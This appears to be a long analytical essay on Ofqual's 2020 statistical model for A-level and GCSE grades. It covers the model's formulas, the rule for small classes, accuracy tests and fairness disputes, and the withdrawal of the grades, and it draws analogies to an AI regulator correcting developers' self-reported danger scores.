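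The formula carries forward a school's past success or failure. In the example, past students beat the national expectation by 4.4 points (42.7 against 38.3), and that advantage remains in c. Although p and q both come from national figures, they are equal and cancel out if the school's intake does not change, which leaves the school with its own past results. Some readers took the opposite view at the time. FFT Education Datalab (2020), a research group that analyses school results, wrote that the adjustment would lower grades at schools whose students usually make more progress than average.

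The formula did not allow for improvement in a school's results. Ofqual considered projecting trends but decided against it because few schools have a steady trend. In an analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools had improved by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016. Assuming no trend was reasonable for most schools, but wrong for the few that were really improving. The formula also put exceptional students at ordinary schools at a disadvantage. If nobody at a school had got an A* in three years and the intake had not changed, P for an A* was zero, and even the top-ranked student would not be predicted one.

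### The national adjustment

Ofqual also predicted each subject's national results from the GCSE results of everyone who had entered. The schools' grades would not automatically add up to this prediction. In a normal year, exam boards correct the mismatch by moving the grade boundaries, the marks a student needs for each grade. In 2020 there were no marks, so they had to construct some.

They gave each grade a range of 100 marks, with B running from 400 to 500, and spread each school's students along the scale by rank. The formula in Ofqual's report is:

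mark = 100 × (k + (P_k − s) / (P_k − P_k+1))

Here k is the student's provisional grade as a number (4 for a B, 5 for an A). P_k is the school's predicted share of students at that grade or better, and P_k+1 is the same share for the next grade up. The student's position in the class, s, is their rank minus a half, divided by the number of students.

The 17th student in the example has an s of 16.5/35, or 0.471. The predicted shares are 0.475 for a B and 0.227 for an A, so the student's mark is about 401, barely a B. The 18th student's mark is about 392, near the top of the Cs.

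The boards then pooled the marks of all students nationwide who had GCSE records and set each boundary to produce the predicted national share. If the boundary for a B rose from 400 to 405, the 17th student would drop to a C, and if it fell to 390, the 18th would move up to a B. Either change could happen without any new information about the student or the school.

Together, these steps could give a student a U in a subject that no one at the school had failed in the previous three years. This happened in a subject with 27 students at one school whose report FFT Education Datalab examined. After the adjustments, the school's predicted failure rate was 2.3%, or 0.6 of a student, which rounds to one, so one student got a U. The school could not check the reasoning because its report combined the effects of the intake and the national adjustment in a single figure.

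### A replacement, not a deduction

For larger entries, the model replaced the teachers' grades and kept only the ranking. The formula for P does not include the teachers' grades, so two schools with the same past results, intake and ranking would have received identical results even if one had submitted careful grades and the other had given every student an A*. Teachers' grades still influenced some results in a few small exceptions, such as five newly reformed GCSEs, mostly in less common languages.

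The published figures made it easy to miss that the model had replaced teachers' grades. Ofqual reported that 58.7% of A-level grades were the same as the teacher's, 39.1% were lower and 2.2% were higher. For most students, the model had produced the same grade without using the teacher's, but Ofqual described the matching grades as "unadjusted", which suggests that the exam boards had looked at the teacher's grade and accepted it.

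An AI regulator that followed Ofqual would ignore the developer's reported 48 in the opening example instead of adding 10 points to it. It would predict the new model's score from independent tests of the developer's earlier models, perhaps with an allowance for the extra computing power used in training. That would be risky, because a new AI model can be much more capable than the last one, whereas most schools' results change little from year to year.

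Ofqual calculated something like a measure of each school's generosity. It took the percentage of students the teachers placed at each grade or better, subtracted the percentage the model predicted, and added up the differences over all the grades. The result is the gap between the average grade the teachers gave and the average grade the model predicted. Ofqual planned to use this gap to let schools whose grades were within a third of a grade of the prediction on average keep more of their own pattern at the in-between grades, not to subtract it from anything.

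It dropped the plan after trying it on real grades for GCSE English language. Teachers had been especially generous around grade 4, the standard pass, and correcting for that risked pushing the neighbouring grades too low. The measure would not have estimated inflation well anyway, because it compared teachers' grades with the model's rather than with verified results. A school that had improved would have looked generous.

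### The rule for small entries

Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight where a school had few students in a subject, either in 2020 or in the past, because past results are a poor guide when there are few of them. In a class of four, for example, one strong student can double the number of A*s.

It measured size with the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers:

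n = 1 / (0.5/current entry + 0.5/past entries)

A school with 6 students in 2020 and 30 in the earlier years has a harmonic mean of 10, although the ordinary average is 18. The rule then worked as follows:

- If n was 5 or less, students got their teachers' grades. The same applied if the school had no past results in the subject.
- If n was between 5 and 15, the exam boards blended the two sources. The weight on the teachers' grades was (15 − n)/10, so it fell steadily from 100% to nothing.
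- If n was 15 or more, only the model counted.

For the school with an n of 10, the teachers' grades and the model's prediction each get half the weight. If the teachers put 80% of students at B or above and the model predicts 50%, the blended figure is 65%.

A class of 8 at a school with 90 past students had an n of 14.7, so its teachers' grades had a weight of just 3%. People often described the rule as protecting classes of fewer than 15, which is therefore only roughly right.

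Mike Cresswell gave a statistical justification for the lower limit of 5 in a note that Ofqual published with its report. He asked how small a class must be before even the most extreme differences between the teachers' grades and the model's would not be convincing evidence of bias. His test checks whether the differences mostly go in one direction. With five students, there are 32 possible patterns of higher and lower, and two of them are completely one-sided. Chance alone would produce one of these two 6.25% of the time. This is above the usual 5% limit, so the test could not rule out chance even if a teacher gave five top grades and the model predicted five fails. With six students the figure is 3.1%, so the test can detect bias.

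The upper limit was more of a compromise, because higher limits would have protected more small classes from unreliable statistics but also let through more of teachers' generous grades. Ofqual simulated the effect on 2019 results, assuming teachers had moved 30% of students up a grade. The national share of A-levels at A or above rose by 0.4 percentage points with limits of 1 and 10, 0.9 with limits of 5 and 15, and 1.5 with limits of 10 and 20.

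Based on 2019 figures, the rule applied to about a fifth of A-level entries, compared with less than 2% in GCSE English and maths. Its effect varied widely by subject. In 2020, results came from the model alone at 71% of schools entering A-level maths but only 3% of those entering music. The share of grades at A or above rose by 0.8 percentage points in maths and 16.5 in music.

Ofqual could have offset this generosity by lowering everyone else's grades until the national totals matched the predictions. It refused, because that would have lowered the grades of students in large classes to make up for the optimism of teachers in small ones. It let the national results rise instead.

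### The smoother formula Ofqual turned down

Ofqual also considered a formula with no limits at all, which it credited to the researcher Tom Benton:

P′ = (nP + 6f) / (n + 6)

Here P is the model's prediction, f is the share of students at that grade or better according to their teachers, and n is again the harmonic mean. In effect, the formula gives the teachers' grades the same weight as six students' results. The two sources count equally when n is 6, and the model's prediction gradually counts for more as n grows. This is close to shrinkage, except that a prediction based on little data moves towards the teachers' grades rather than the average of similar schools.

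The table compares the two rules for a school where the model predicts 50% at B or above and the teachers say 80%.

| n | Weight on teachers, rule used | Result | Weight on teachers, rejected formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 67% | 70% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 55% | 66% |
| 10 | 50% | 65% | 38% | 61% |
| 15 | 0% | 50% | 29% | 59% |
| 50 | 0% | 50% | 11% | 53% |

Ofqual objected that the formula never reduces the weight on teachers' grades to zero. Even a fairly large school would get noticeably better results by being generous, and Ofqual had decided that statistics should settle the results of larger entries. Using the formula up to a certain size and the model alone above that would have treated two schools with almost the same number of students very differently. The sloping rule avoided this and completely protected the smallest classes from unreliable predictions.

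The objection is sound, but the amounts involved were modest. If a school with an n of 50 submitted grades 14 points above the model's prediction, roughly the national excess over 2019 at grade B, the rejected formula would have raised its result by 1.5 points. Under the rule Ofqual used, a school with an n of 5 kept all 14. The rejected formula would have counted a little of the teachers' generosity at every school, whereas Ofqual's rule counted much of it for small entries and none for large ones. In most large classes, the grade a teacher submitted for a student therefore could not affect the result.

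## How accurate the 2020 grades were, and who lost by them

Nobody can check the 2020 grades against exam results, because the exams never took place. Ofqual instead tested its model by predicting each student's 2019 A-level grade from 2016 to 2018 results, then counting how often the prediction matched the actual grade.

### Tests on the 2019 results

Ofqual compared eleven models in this way. Three were versions of the Direct Centre Performance model, and the other eight used regression, which fits a statistical relationship between students' earlier results and their later marks or grades. Across four A-levels and four GCSEs, the version Ofqual chose predicted from 39% (GCSE music) to 75% (GCSE English language) of grades correctly. The weakest model predicted 22% to 38% correctly.

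The chosen version was not the most accurate in any of the eight subjects, although it was never more than about two percentage points behind the best. One close alternative was more accurate in all eight. It relied less on a school's past results when there were few of them, which is the idea behind shrinkage. It was 1.7 percentage points more accurate in A-level religious studies but only 0.1 in GCSE English language.

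Ofqual rejected the rival version partly because its errors depended more on who attended the school. At grade 4 in GCSE English language, each extra percentage point of students with special educational needs was associated with an over-prediction of 0.15 points in the rival version and 0.05 in the chosen one. Ofqual therefore gave up a little accuracy to spread the errors more evenly between types of school. A regulator that used shrinkage on AI developers would face a similar choice, because the method is least accurate for developers that are unlike the average.

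The table shows how the chosen version did in a range of A-levels, counting schools of every size.

| A-level | Students | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 63,580 | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 83,898 | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| Physics | 36,025 | 58.5% | 95.5% |
| French | 7,589 | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| Music | 5,056 | 47.0% | 91.9% |
| German | 2,857 | 42.1% | 87.0% |
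| Italian | 799 | 26.7% | 75.0% |

In maths alone, about 33,000 students would have received the wrong grade.

Ofqual's summary gave a more favourable figure, reporting that in 51 of the 55 A-levels it tested, the model put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result. That count leaves out schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. With those schools included, it falls to 41. Ofqual had a fair reason to exclude them, since it planned to give teachers' grades more weight in small classes, but it could not test how accurate those grades would be.

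"Within one grade" is also an easy standard to meet. Giving every A-level student in England a B in 2019 would have been within one grade for 68% of them and exactly right for 26%. The model did far better than that, but exact matches matter more, because a student who needs an A for a university place can lose it by a single grade.

Exam grades aren't perfectly reliable either. Ofqual regularly estimates how likely students are to get the grade a senior examiner would have given them, and it reported that its model's exact-match rates fell within a similar range. Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's director for strategy and research, told MPs that Ofqual "took some comfort" from this (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020). But the ranges can be similar even if the two rates differ widely in individual subjects. Examiners presumably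 agree more often in maths, where most answers are plainly right or wrong, than in history, yet the model did worse in maths than in history.

### The assumption about rankings

The main weakness of the tests is that Ofqual assumed teachers would rank their students perfectly. Those rankings decided which student got which grade in 2020. No rankings existed for 2019, so Ofqual ranked students by their marks in the same exam whose results it was trying to predict.

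Suppose that in a class of ten, three students would get an A, four a B and three a C, and that the model predicts exactly those numbers. If the students are ranked by their real marks, all ten grades are correct. If a teacher swaps the third-best and fourth-best students, the third-best wrongly gets a B and the fourth-best wrongly gets an A. Accuracy falls to 80%, even though the predicted numbers of each grade were correct.

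The exact-match rates in the table are therefore closer to an upper limit on the model's accuracy in 2020 than to an estimate of it. Ofqual acknowledged this in one place, where it said the accuracy depended on correct rankings. Elsewhere it said the only limitation of using real marks was that some students would tie.

The tests also made the model look less accurate than it was, because they left out the special treatment of small entries and most of the GCSE tests had only one year of past results to draw on. Ofqual thought that having only one year lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. These effects are small, but nobody knows how much teachers' mistakes in ranking lowered accuracy.

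Accuracy also varied between schools. It was lower in smaller classes and, in A-level biology, at schools with weaker past results. Ofqual pointed out that the errors went in both directions, so weaker schools as a group did not lose out. But their students were more likely to get a wrong grade.

### How far the grades fell

The exam boards lowered 39.1% of A-level grades, or about 281,000. Most fell by one grade. About 25,000 fell by two or more, including roughly 1,400 that fell by at least three.

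Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. This figure measures agreement with estimates that Ofqual itself considered too generous, not the accuracy of the grades. Some of the agreement was also automatic, because in the smallest classes the teacher's grade was the final grade.

### Strong students at schools with weak results

The model was least suited to a student who was much stronger than anyone the school had recently taught. Imagine a school that entered 60 students for a subject over three years, none of whom got an A*. All 60 had GCSE results in the fifth of the ten national bands. The 2020 class has 20 students, all with GCSE records, which put 19 of them in the same band and one in the top band.

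In the subject Ofqual used as its example, 36.1% of top-band students nationally got an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth band. The expected share of A*s for this school therefore rises from 0.5% to 2.3% because of the one strong student. The school's own record is zero, so the prediction is:

0 + (2.3 − 0.5) = 1.8%

In a class of 20, that is 0.36 of a student, which rounds to none. The top student gets an A at best, unless the national adjustment lifts them over the boundary. A teacher who had seen this student get an A* in every practice exam could only put them first in the ranking.

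Ofqual knew about the problem and looked for such students before results day. Its *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) describes two searches, one for students whose GCSE results were unusual for their school and the other for students whose teacher's grade was unusual. Both counted only students at or near the top of the ranking whose calculated grade differed from the teacher's. The first flagged 0.4% of entries and the second 0.3%, which would be roughly 2,900 and 2,200 A-level grades.

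These figures are not counts of wrong grades, because without exam results Ofqual couldn't tell which of the flagged students would have done better. It described its thresholds as largely arbitrary. The searches would also have missed a class that was strong as a whole, perhaps because of a new teacher, since no one in it would have stood out.

Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told the House of Commons Education Committee that lawyers had advised against extra rules for these students, because the rules would have involved arbitrary judgements. Ofqual relied on appeals instead, and was exploring with the exam boards how to tell students on results day if they probably had a good case. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) confirms that the appeals process was never used, because the grades were withdrawn first.

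Weak students at strong schools, by contrast, probably received some grades that were too high. They had no reason to complain, so the public heard much less about them. A model's grades can be accurate on average and still be wrong for both groups.

The 2020 grades were also more predictable in general, with fewer students than in an ordinary year doing better or worse than their record suggested. Ofqual's measures of students and schools, including GCSE results, explained 28% of the variation in A-level maths grades in 2019 and 41% in 2020.

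### The dispute over poorer students

On 14 August, the day after students received their A-level results, the Department for Education confirmed that the model had lowered poorer students' grades more often. Compared with teachers' grades, the share of results at C or above fell by 10.42 percentage points for students from lower socioeconomic groups and by 8.34 for those from higher ones. Ofqual replied that the final grade was what mattered, and that the gaps between groups in final grades had changed no more than in a normal year.

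Both statements can be true, because they use different starting points. The invented figures below show the percentage of students at C or above.

| | Normal exam year | Teachers' grades | Cut by the model | Final grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer students | 80.0 | 88.3 | 8.3 | 80.0 |
| Poorer students | 74.0 | 84.4 | 10.4 | 74.0 |
| Gap | 6.0 | 3.9 | | 6.0 |

Teachers' grades had narrowed the gap between poorer students and the rest. The model then cut poorer students' results by more, which returned the gap to its size in a normal year.

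This could have happened without teachers favouring poorer students. Richer students get more A grades, and a student who would get an A anyway can't be lifted over the C boundary. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) found a similar effect across schools. Teachers' grades rose most where past results had been lowest, probably because those schools had more room to improve.

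Ofqual's own analysis supports its claim about gaps in final grades. Among A-level maths students with similar GCSE results and other characteristics, those from the most deprived areas scored 0.09 of a grade lower in 2019 than those from the least deprived areas. In 2020 the gap was 0.05. In French there was almost no gap in either year.

Taylor made a stronger claim to MPs, that poorer students did better with the model than they would have with teachers' grades. The department's figures show the reverse at grade C and above, where the model widened the gap by about two points compared with teachers' grades. The claim may be true at the top grades. Taylor referred to "strong candidates from disadvantaged communities", and the Economics Observatory reports that high achievers at state schools get lower predictions for their university applications than similar students at private schools.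 If teachers' 2020 grades had the same fault, the model could have helped some of these students, though not those at schools where nobody had recently got a top grade.

The disagreement is partly about what a correction should achieve. Ofqual said its process was meant neither to reduce nor to widen existing inequalities, and by that standard it largely succeeded. Someone who thinks the usual gap in grades is unfair, or that teachers had seen abilities that exams miss, would not accept that standard.

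### Private schools and small classes

The rule for small entries helped private schools because they tend to have smaller classes. It also helped anyone taking an unusual subject. In Latin, 72% of schools had entries small enough for teachers' grades to stand, and the share of A*s was 19.2 percentage points above the national prediction. In sociology, the corresponding figures were 11% and 0.2 points.

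Some of the rise in small subjects may have had another cause. FFT Education Datalab noticed that students in very small classes often received identical constructed marks. The exam boards then couldn't move a grade boundary slightly without changing the grades of a large group. This may have limited how far they could lower the results.

Large sixth-form and further education colleges benefited little from the rule. When the committee's chair said that these colleges teach more of the poorer students and had lost out, Taylor answered, "We did know about it." But Taylor maintained that standardisation had reduced the advantage that private schools would have had if every teacher's grade had stood.

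Whether the gap between private and state schools widened also depends on the starting point. Suppose that in an exam year 45% of private-school grades and 25% of state-school grades are A or above, a gap of 20 points. Teachers then submit grades that raise those shares to 58% and 35%, a gap of 23 points. If the teachers' grades are kept for a fifth of private-school entries and a tenth of state-school entries, and the rest follow the exam-year pattern, the final shares are 47.6% and 26%. The gap is then 21.6 points, smaller than under teachers' grades but larger than in an exam year, so Taylor and the critics are both right.

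The example works only because the private-school teachers were more generous (13 points against 10). If both had been equally generous, the rule would have widened the gap on either comparison. Taylor gave no figures for the claim. Stratton and colleagues found that teachers' grades rose slightly more at private schools than elsewhere, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it.

### Whether teachers or the model came closer

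Nationally, the model's results were much more believable. Under the model, the share of A-level grades at A or above rose by only 2.4 percentage points from 2019. After the government and Ofqual gave students the higher of the two grades, the rise was almost 13 points, to 38.1%, according to *Highlights from research on the progression of Key Stage 4 and 5*, a review of research on students affected by the pandemic.

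It is much harder to say which grade was more accurate for a particular student. Stratton and colleagues found that teachers' grades were about half a grade above those of earlier years, but they had no 2020 exam results to compare them with, so they looked at whether the usual patterns had changed. Small classes received slightly more generous grades, and students in the most deprived areas gained a little relative to others. After allowing for earlier attainment, the student and school characteristics they studied explained, in total, less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades.

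This suggests that teachers were generous to most kinds of student by similar amounts. It doesn't show that individual schools were equally generous, and differences between schools were Ofqual's main reason for rejecting a flat deduction. An AI regulator could investigate such differences more easily, because it can re-test a model whose score it has corrected, whereas Ofqual could not hold the exams afterwards.

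In earlier years, teachers' predictions for individual students were often wrong. *Calculated grades, predicted grades, forecasted grades and actual A level grades* compares 237,030 predictions for applicants to medical school between 2010 and 2018 with the grades they later got. The predictions were correct in 48.8% of cases, too high in 44.7% and too low in 6.5%. Predicted grades also forecast students' performance in medical training less accurately than exam grades did.

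By comparison, Ofqual's model was right for 65% of students in biology and 63% in chemistry, two subjects that medical applicants often take. The comparison is unfair to teachers, who made the university predictions months before the exams and had reason to be optimistic, while the model was given a perfect ranking. With real rankings, the model's lead would have been smaller and might have disappeared.

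Teachers' grades tended to be too generous, whereas the model's grades were roughly right on average but too high for some students and too low for others. Correcting for teachers' generosity made the national results credible, but it did not necessarily make a given student's grade more accurate.

University results could provide better evidence. Cambridge Assessment's *Tracking the June 2020 Key Stage 5 cohort* followed these students into further and higher education, and recorded where they went and what they studied, but not how well they did. The most informative students would be those who got an A from their teachers and a B from the model. The teachers' grades were probably more accurate if these students' degree results resembled those of students given an A by both, and the model's probably were if they resembled those of students given a B by both. Nobody appears to have published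 this comparison.

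## Why the 2020 grades were withdrawn

Students in England received the model's A-level grades on Thursday 13 August 2020. By the following Monday, the government and Ofqual had abandoned them in favour of teachers' grades. Officials had predicted most of the objections in March, but a public consultation in April had found support for the plan.

### What officials expected in March

Ofqual wanted to hold the exams. If that proved impossible, it saw two alternatives: adjusting teachers' estimates with statistics, or issuing a school leaving certificate that would state teachers' estimates without presenting them as exam grades. Ofqual thought the certificate might "command more public confidence and be less open to challenge", according to its statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

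On 17 March, Ofqual sent the Department for Education a paper on the risks of adjusted estimates. Teachers' generosity would vary between schools in ways that Ofqual could not allow for. The method would be hard to explain, and students would have no obvious way to appeal. People might also accuse Ofqual of ignoring how well students were doing and lowering their grades because of other students' past results, which Ofqual thought "might be difficult to defend publicly".

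The government cancelled the exams the next day. Oldroyd (2025), in *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*, could find no record of exactly how ministers reached that decision. On 31 March, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, formally directed Ofqual to keep grades in line with earlier years. His direction also limited appeals to whether exam boards had used the right data and followed the process, and ruled out reopening teachers' judgements.

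Ofqual could have refused. Taylor, its chair, told the House of Commons Education Committee that Ofqual may reject a direction that contradicts its legal duties, which include maintaining standards and public confidence. In its inquiry statement, Ofqual acknowledges that these duties sometimes conflict, because steady standards can produce results the public dislikes. In such cases, Ofqual sees its job as explaining the results.

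### What people agreed to in April

Ofqual consulted the public from 15 to 29 April and received 12,623 responses. Of these, 89% agreed with the aims of standardisation, which were to give students the grades they would probably have achieved, treat subjects consistently, use a method people could understand, protect students from systematic disadvantage, and choose something the exam boards could deliver.

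Support was much weaker, at only 54%, for the proposal that would decide grades, which was to rely more on statistics than on teachers' grades. Students and parents were more cautious than schools. Oldroyd reports that only 45% of teacher unions and representative groups agreed with even the aims.

Nobody who answered knew what grade the model would give them. A student could sincerely agree in April that grades should be comparable between schools, then lose a university place in August because of how the model made them comparable. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the grading models used across the UK, found that where the exam regulators had tested public acceptance, they had mostly asked about the process of calculating grades and not about its effect on individuals. An AI regulator could make the same mistake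 by asking developers whether danger scores should be comparable. Most would probably agree, but the regulator would learn little about how they would react when a correction delayed a product.

The plan also got worse after people had agreed to it. In the spring, officials expected that a student with a disappointing grade could sit an exam in the autumn and start university in January. But schools stayed closed to most pupils, and universities made no arrangements for late entry. Taylor told MPs that by July the autumn exams were no longer a reasonable alternative.

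### The last weeks before the results

Ofqual presented the model to the public on 21 July. Sally Collier, its chief regulator, said most grades would match the teacher's and almost all would be within one grade. That was accurate, but it gave little warning that exam boards would lower nearly two in five A-level grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the exam regulators had not fully communicated the models' limits or the uncertainty in their results.

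Ofqual held back the formulas and the definition of a small class until results day because it feared that some students would work out their grades early. The Education Committee had asked for the whole model in July.

Sir Jon Coles, who ran the school group United Learning, wanted teachers' grades to count for more. Ofqual replied that this would reward schools that graded generously. Coles later told the Covid inquiry that he had warned Williamson of "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people, and that Williamson had answered that Coles might be right but it was too late. Williamson did not recall saying this, according to the education magazine Tes.

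At a meeting on 23 July, the exam boards raised the opposite concern, that the rule for small classes was too lenient in some subjects. Teachers had been optimistic more often than Ofqual had assumed in its simulations. The boards suggested several remedies, including accepting teachers' grades in every A-level, but could not agree on one. Ofqual kept the rule, partly because 24 July was the last day it could make changes and still get results to the university admissions service on time.

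A week after that deadline, Taylor asked whether the model had a "flattening effect" on high achievers at low-performing schools. Meadows, Ofqual's research director, acknowledged that nobody had done that analysis and added it to her team's list. Tim Oates, of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, thought the model might treat 400 to 4,000 students at one exam board unfairly, though it was unclear what he counted as unfair.

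Ofqual's own searches had found unusual grades, but it left them to the appeals process. Taylor later explained that Ofqual's lawyers thought late changes would "quite likely" lead a court to reject the whole approach (Booth, 2021, *Ex-Ofqual chair*). The Office for Statistics Regulation judged that the outcry over such cases was predictable, and that people should have examined each one as part of checking the model.

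It also found too little outside challenge. Ofqual had consulted around 20 technical experts from the exam boards and an advisory group of ten, one of whom was associated with the Royal Statistical Society. But professional statisticians had limited agreement about the method. The society had offered to help but felt that Ofqual's conditions were too strict to accept, according to the committee's chair.

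### From Scotland's reversal to England's

Scotland published its results on 4 August, after lowering about a quarter of teachers' grades. Critics objected that the cuts had fallen hardest on students in poor areas. On 11 August, the Scottish government gave students their teachers' grades instead.

Williamson responded the same evening with a "triple lock". Students could accept the calculated grade, appeal to get their mock exam grade instead, or sit a real exam in the autumn. Mock exams are practice papers that schools set and mark themselves. Ofqual had told the department that it had not consulted on the idea or agreed to it, but the department announced it anyway and left Ofqual to decide what counted as a valid mock.

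Mike Cresswell, the Ofqual board member who had written the statistical justification for the small-class rule, dissented in a letter the next day. He argued that schools' mock exams varied as much as their methods of estimating grades, that some students had never taken a mock, and that better-resourced schools and parents would be more likely to appeal. Taylor shared many of these concerns. In an email that day, he wrote that they had retreated from "a valid and fair algorithm to a less valid approach" because the public would not accept an algorithm.

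The A-level results came out on 13 August. EdCentral reports that Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, told the inquiry she "could not believe" England had repeated Scotland's problem a week later.

At about 3pm on Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published its rules for mock appeals. Its board had already decided that a mock result should not raise a student's grade above the teacher's. Head teachers had taken mock results into account when they certified the teachers' grades, so they would have contradicted their own signed statements by claiming higher ones. Taylor told MPs that the department and Williamson's office had agreed the rules beforehand. But that evening Williamson telephoned Collier and then Taylor to object that the rules did not match government policy. The board met at around 10pm, and Ofqual took the rules down that night.

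By then the board saw little point in continuing. Taylor expected that the mock route would in effect give 85% to 90% of candidates their teacher's grade. A few would miss out because they had no mock result, and the delay would put university places at risk. Ofqual decided on Sunday evening to use teachers' grades for everyone, and the government announced the change on 17 August. Students whose calculated grade was higher than their teacher's kept it.

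Collier resigned on 25 August. The government also removed Jonathan Slater, the education department's most senior official, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level row*.

### Whether a better model would have survived

The minister's direction largely determined how many students would lose out, whatever model Ofqual used, although the simplest explanation for the failure is that Ofqual chose a bad one. Teachers gave A* to 5.0 percentage points more entries than Ofqual's model did. The gaps were 10.1 points at A or above, 11.1 at B, 9.0 at C, 4.1 at D and 1.5 at E. These gaps add up to 40.8, so moving from the teachers' grades to the model's national results took about 41 one-grade reductions for every 100 entries. Matching the 2019 results exactly would have taken about 52.

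A different model with the same national results could not have made the total loss of grades any smaller. It could have lowered different students' grades, or affected fewer students by taking two or three grades from some of them, though those larger reductions would have caused their own outcry.

Which students were affected still mattered, because much of the anger was about individual cases that looked absurd. A model that handled strong students at weak schools better would have given newspapers fewer such cases to report. Taylor thought this would not have been enough. He told MPs that Scotland had combined teachers' grades with statistics much more than England had, and that people there were no more willing to accept the results.

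The Office for Statistics Regulation likewise noted that the models in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland differed and that all four lost public confidence. But it also noted that all four relied heavily on schools' past results, so we cannot tell from their failure whether people would have rejected a model that left those results out.

Ireland provides a partial test. Its government removed schools' past results from its grading model after the British protests and published the grades on 7 September 2020. The model still lowered about 17% of teachers' grades, but the government kept it. In 2021, the Irish High Court dismissed a challenge by a student from a high-performing school who objected to the removal of past results.

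Ireland's experience counts against the view that people will never accept statistically lowered grades. Taylor gave his evidence to MPs five days before the Irish results came out. But Ireland differed from England in more than its use of past results. It lowered less than half the share of grades that England did and accepted a clear rise in results over earlier years. Irish ministers had also seen what happened in Britain. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences, though lowering fewer grades seems at least as important as changing the model.

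### Whether appeals or earlier disclosure would have helped

Ofqual had designed its appeals for rare errors. Students could appeal directly only if they alleged bias or discrimination. Otherwise their school had to appeal for them, and it could do so only if the exam board had used the wrong data or the school had evidence that its 2020 students were unlike earlier ones, such as an improvement in results sustained over two years. Two weeks before results day, Ofqual's board was still worried that the guidance did not cover individual students who stood out from their class.

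Taylor told MPs that about 0.2% of grades were anomalous in this way, or roughly 1,400 A-level grades. A good appeals process might have helped most of these students if it worked quickly enough to save their university places. It could have done little for the rest of the 281,000 grades that the exam boards had lowered. Ofqual believed that about a third of students would have got a different grade in a real exam, but nobody could tell which ones, and there was no independent work to check. A generous appeals process would have given most students their teacher's grade, and the appeals based on mock exams were moving towards that result.

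Earlier disclosure would at least have given critics time to find the worst cases. Ofqual's reason for secrecy did little to justify hiding the model's general effects, since Ofqual could have published worked examples without revealing anyone's grade. But openness might only have started the revolt sooner. Huy Duong, who had analysed results at an Oxford school and warned MPs months in advance, commented under Booth's article that Ofqual would never have won broad support if people had known how the model worked. If he was right, disclosure would have helped mainly by forcing ministers to reconsider in June or July, when they still had other options.

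### Whether the task was impossible

Taylor wrote in a letter to MPs that it appeared "unlikely that we could ever have delivered this policy successfully". In his view, neither appeals nor autumn exams could make up for the unfairness students felt at receiving a lower grade than they and their teachers believed they could achieve, without having the chance to sit the exam. In 2021 he called the episode a "gross miscalculation" about how it was acceptable to treat people. He said officials had known that many grades would be wrong but had given too much weight to keeping the system running normally.

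This explanation suits Ofqual, because it moves the blame from the regulator's design to the minister's policy, but evidence from before the event supports it. Ofqual had listed most of the objections in March, and by 1 May officials were warning ministers of "widespread dissatisfaction", as BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support* reports. The Office for Statistics Regulation took the milder view that public confidence was always going to be extremely difficult to win, but that some different choices might have helped.

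The Irish case supports the milder view. Students would probably not have accepted national results kept close to 2019's when their teachers' grades were so much higher. Ofqual let results rise a little, but ministers would have had to allow a much larger rise to bring the number of students who lost out down to Ireland's level.

### What the reversal cost

Returning to teachers' grades raised results sharply, but students at some schools gained less than others. These schools had checked their grades against past results and submitted cautious ones, expecting Ofqual to lower the grades of more generous schools. After the reversal, their students competed for university places with students whose schools had been less careful. Julie Swan, an Ofqual director, told MPs that an inflated grade was not necessarily an advantage, since it might lead a student onto a course they were not ready for.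 That would be little comfort to a student who had missed a place. A regulator that announces a correction and then drops it puts those who reported most honestly in the meantime at a disadvantage.

More students now met the conditions of their university offers than universities had planned for. The government lifted the limit it had placed on student numbers for that year. Taylor expected that some universities would need to give extra teaching support, that more students might drop out, and that those who deferred would take places from the next year's applicants.

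The change also affected qualifications outside Ofqual's model. About 450,000 students were waiting for grades in BTECs, which are mainly vocational courses. The exam board Pearson had used a separate method for these, but it withdrew the results the evening before GCSE results day so that BTEC students would not be worse off than A-level students. Some BTEC students did not get their grades until after 28 August.

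Grades took three years to return to near their earlier level. The government cancelled exams again in 2021, and the share of A-levels at A or above in England reached 44.3%. When exams resumed in 2022, Ofqual aimed for results about midway between those of 2019 and 2021. In 2023 the share fell to 26.5%, close to the 25.2% of 2019. The same grade therefore means different things for students who left school only a few years apart.

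The episode may also have made officials less willing to use statistics. The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would avoid statistical models for fear of a similar backlash, even where they would be useful. It cited Williamson's promise in January 2021 to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms". Four months earlier, Taylor had told MPs that Ofqual was strongly against relying on teachers' grades for a second year.

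## Estimating a developer's inflation from its past reports

For most A-level entries, Ofqual had three years of exam results to predict from. An AI regulator would have at most a handful of checked reports on each developer, so it would first have to work out how much it can learn from so few.

A simple model treats each reported score as a sum:

report = true value + lean + noise

The lean is the constant part of the error, and the noise is the part due to chance. A lean that flatters the developer is negative on a danger test, so the report in the opening example breaks down as 48 = 58 − 10 + 0.

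### Why reports alone are not enough

A regulator sees only the total, so the 48 could be a true 58 with a lean of −10 or a true 48 with no lean. The regulator can't tell which from further reports by the same developer, because each of them also fits both explanations.

*A Regression Approach to Fairer Grading* (Vanderbei, Scharf and Marlow, 2012) addresses the same problem in university courses, some of which grade more generously than others. It models each grade as the student's aptitude plus the course's "inflatedness" plus an error. Because students take several courses, the method can compare the same students' grades in different courses. In a small invented example, two students both average 3.00, but their estimated aptitudes are 3.16 and 2.84 once the method adjusts for the courses they took.

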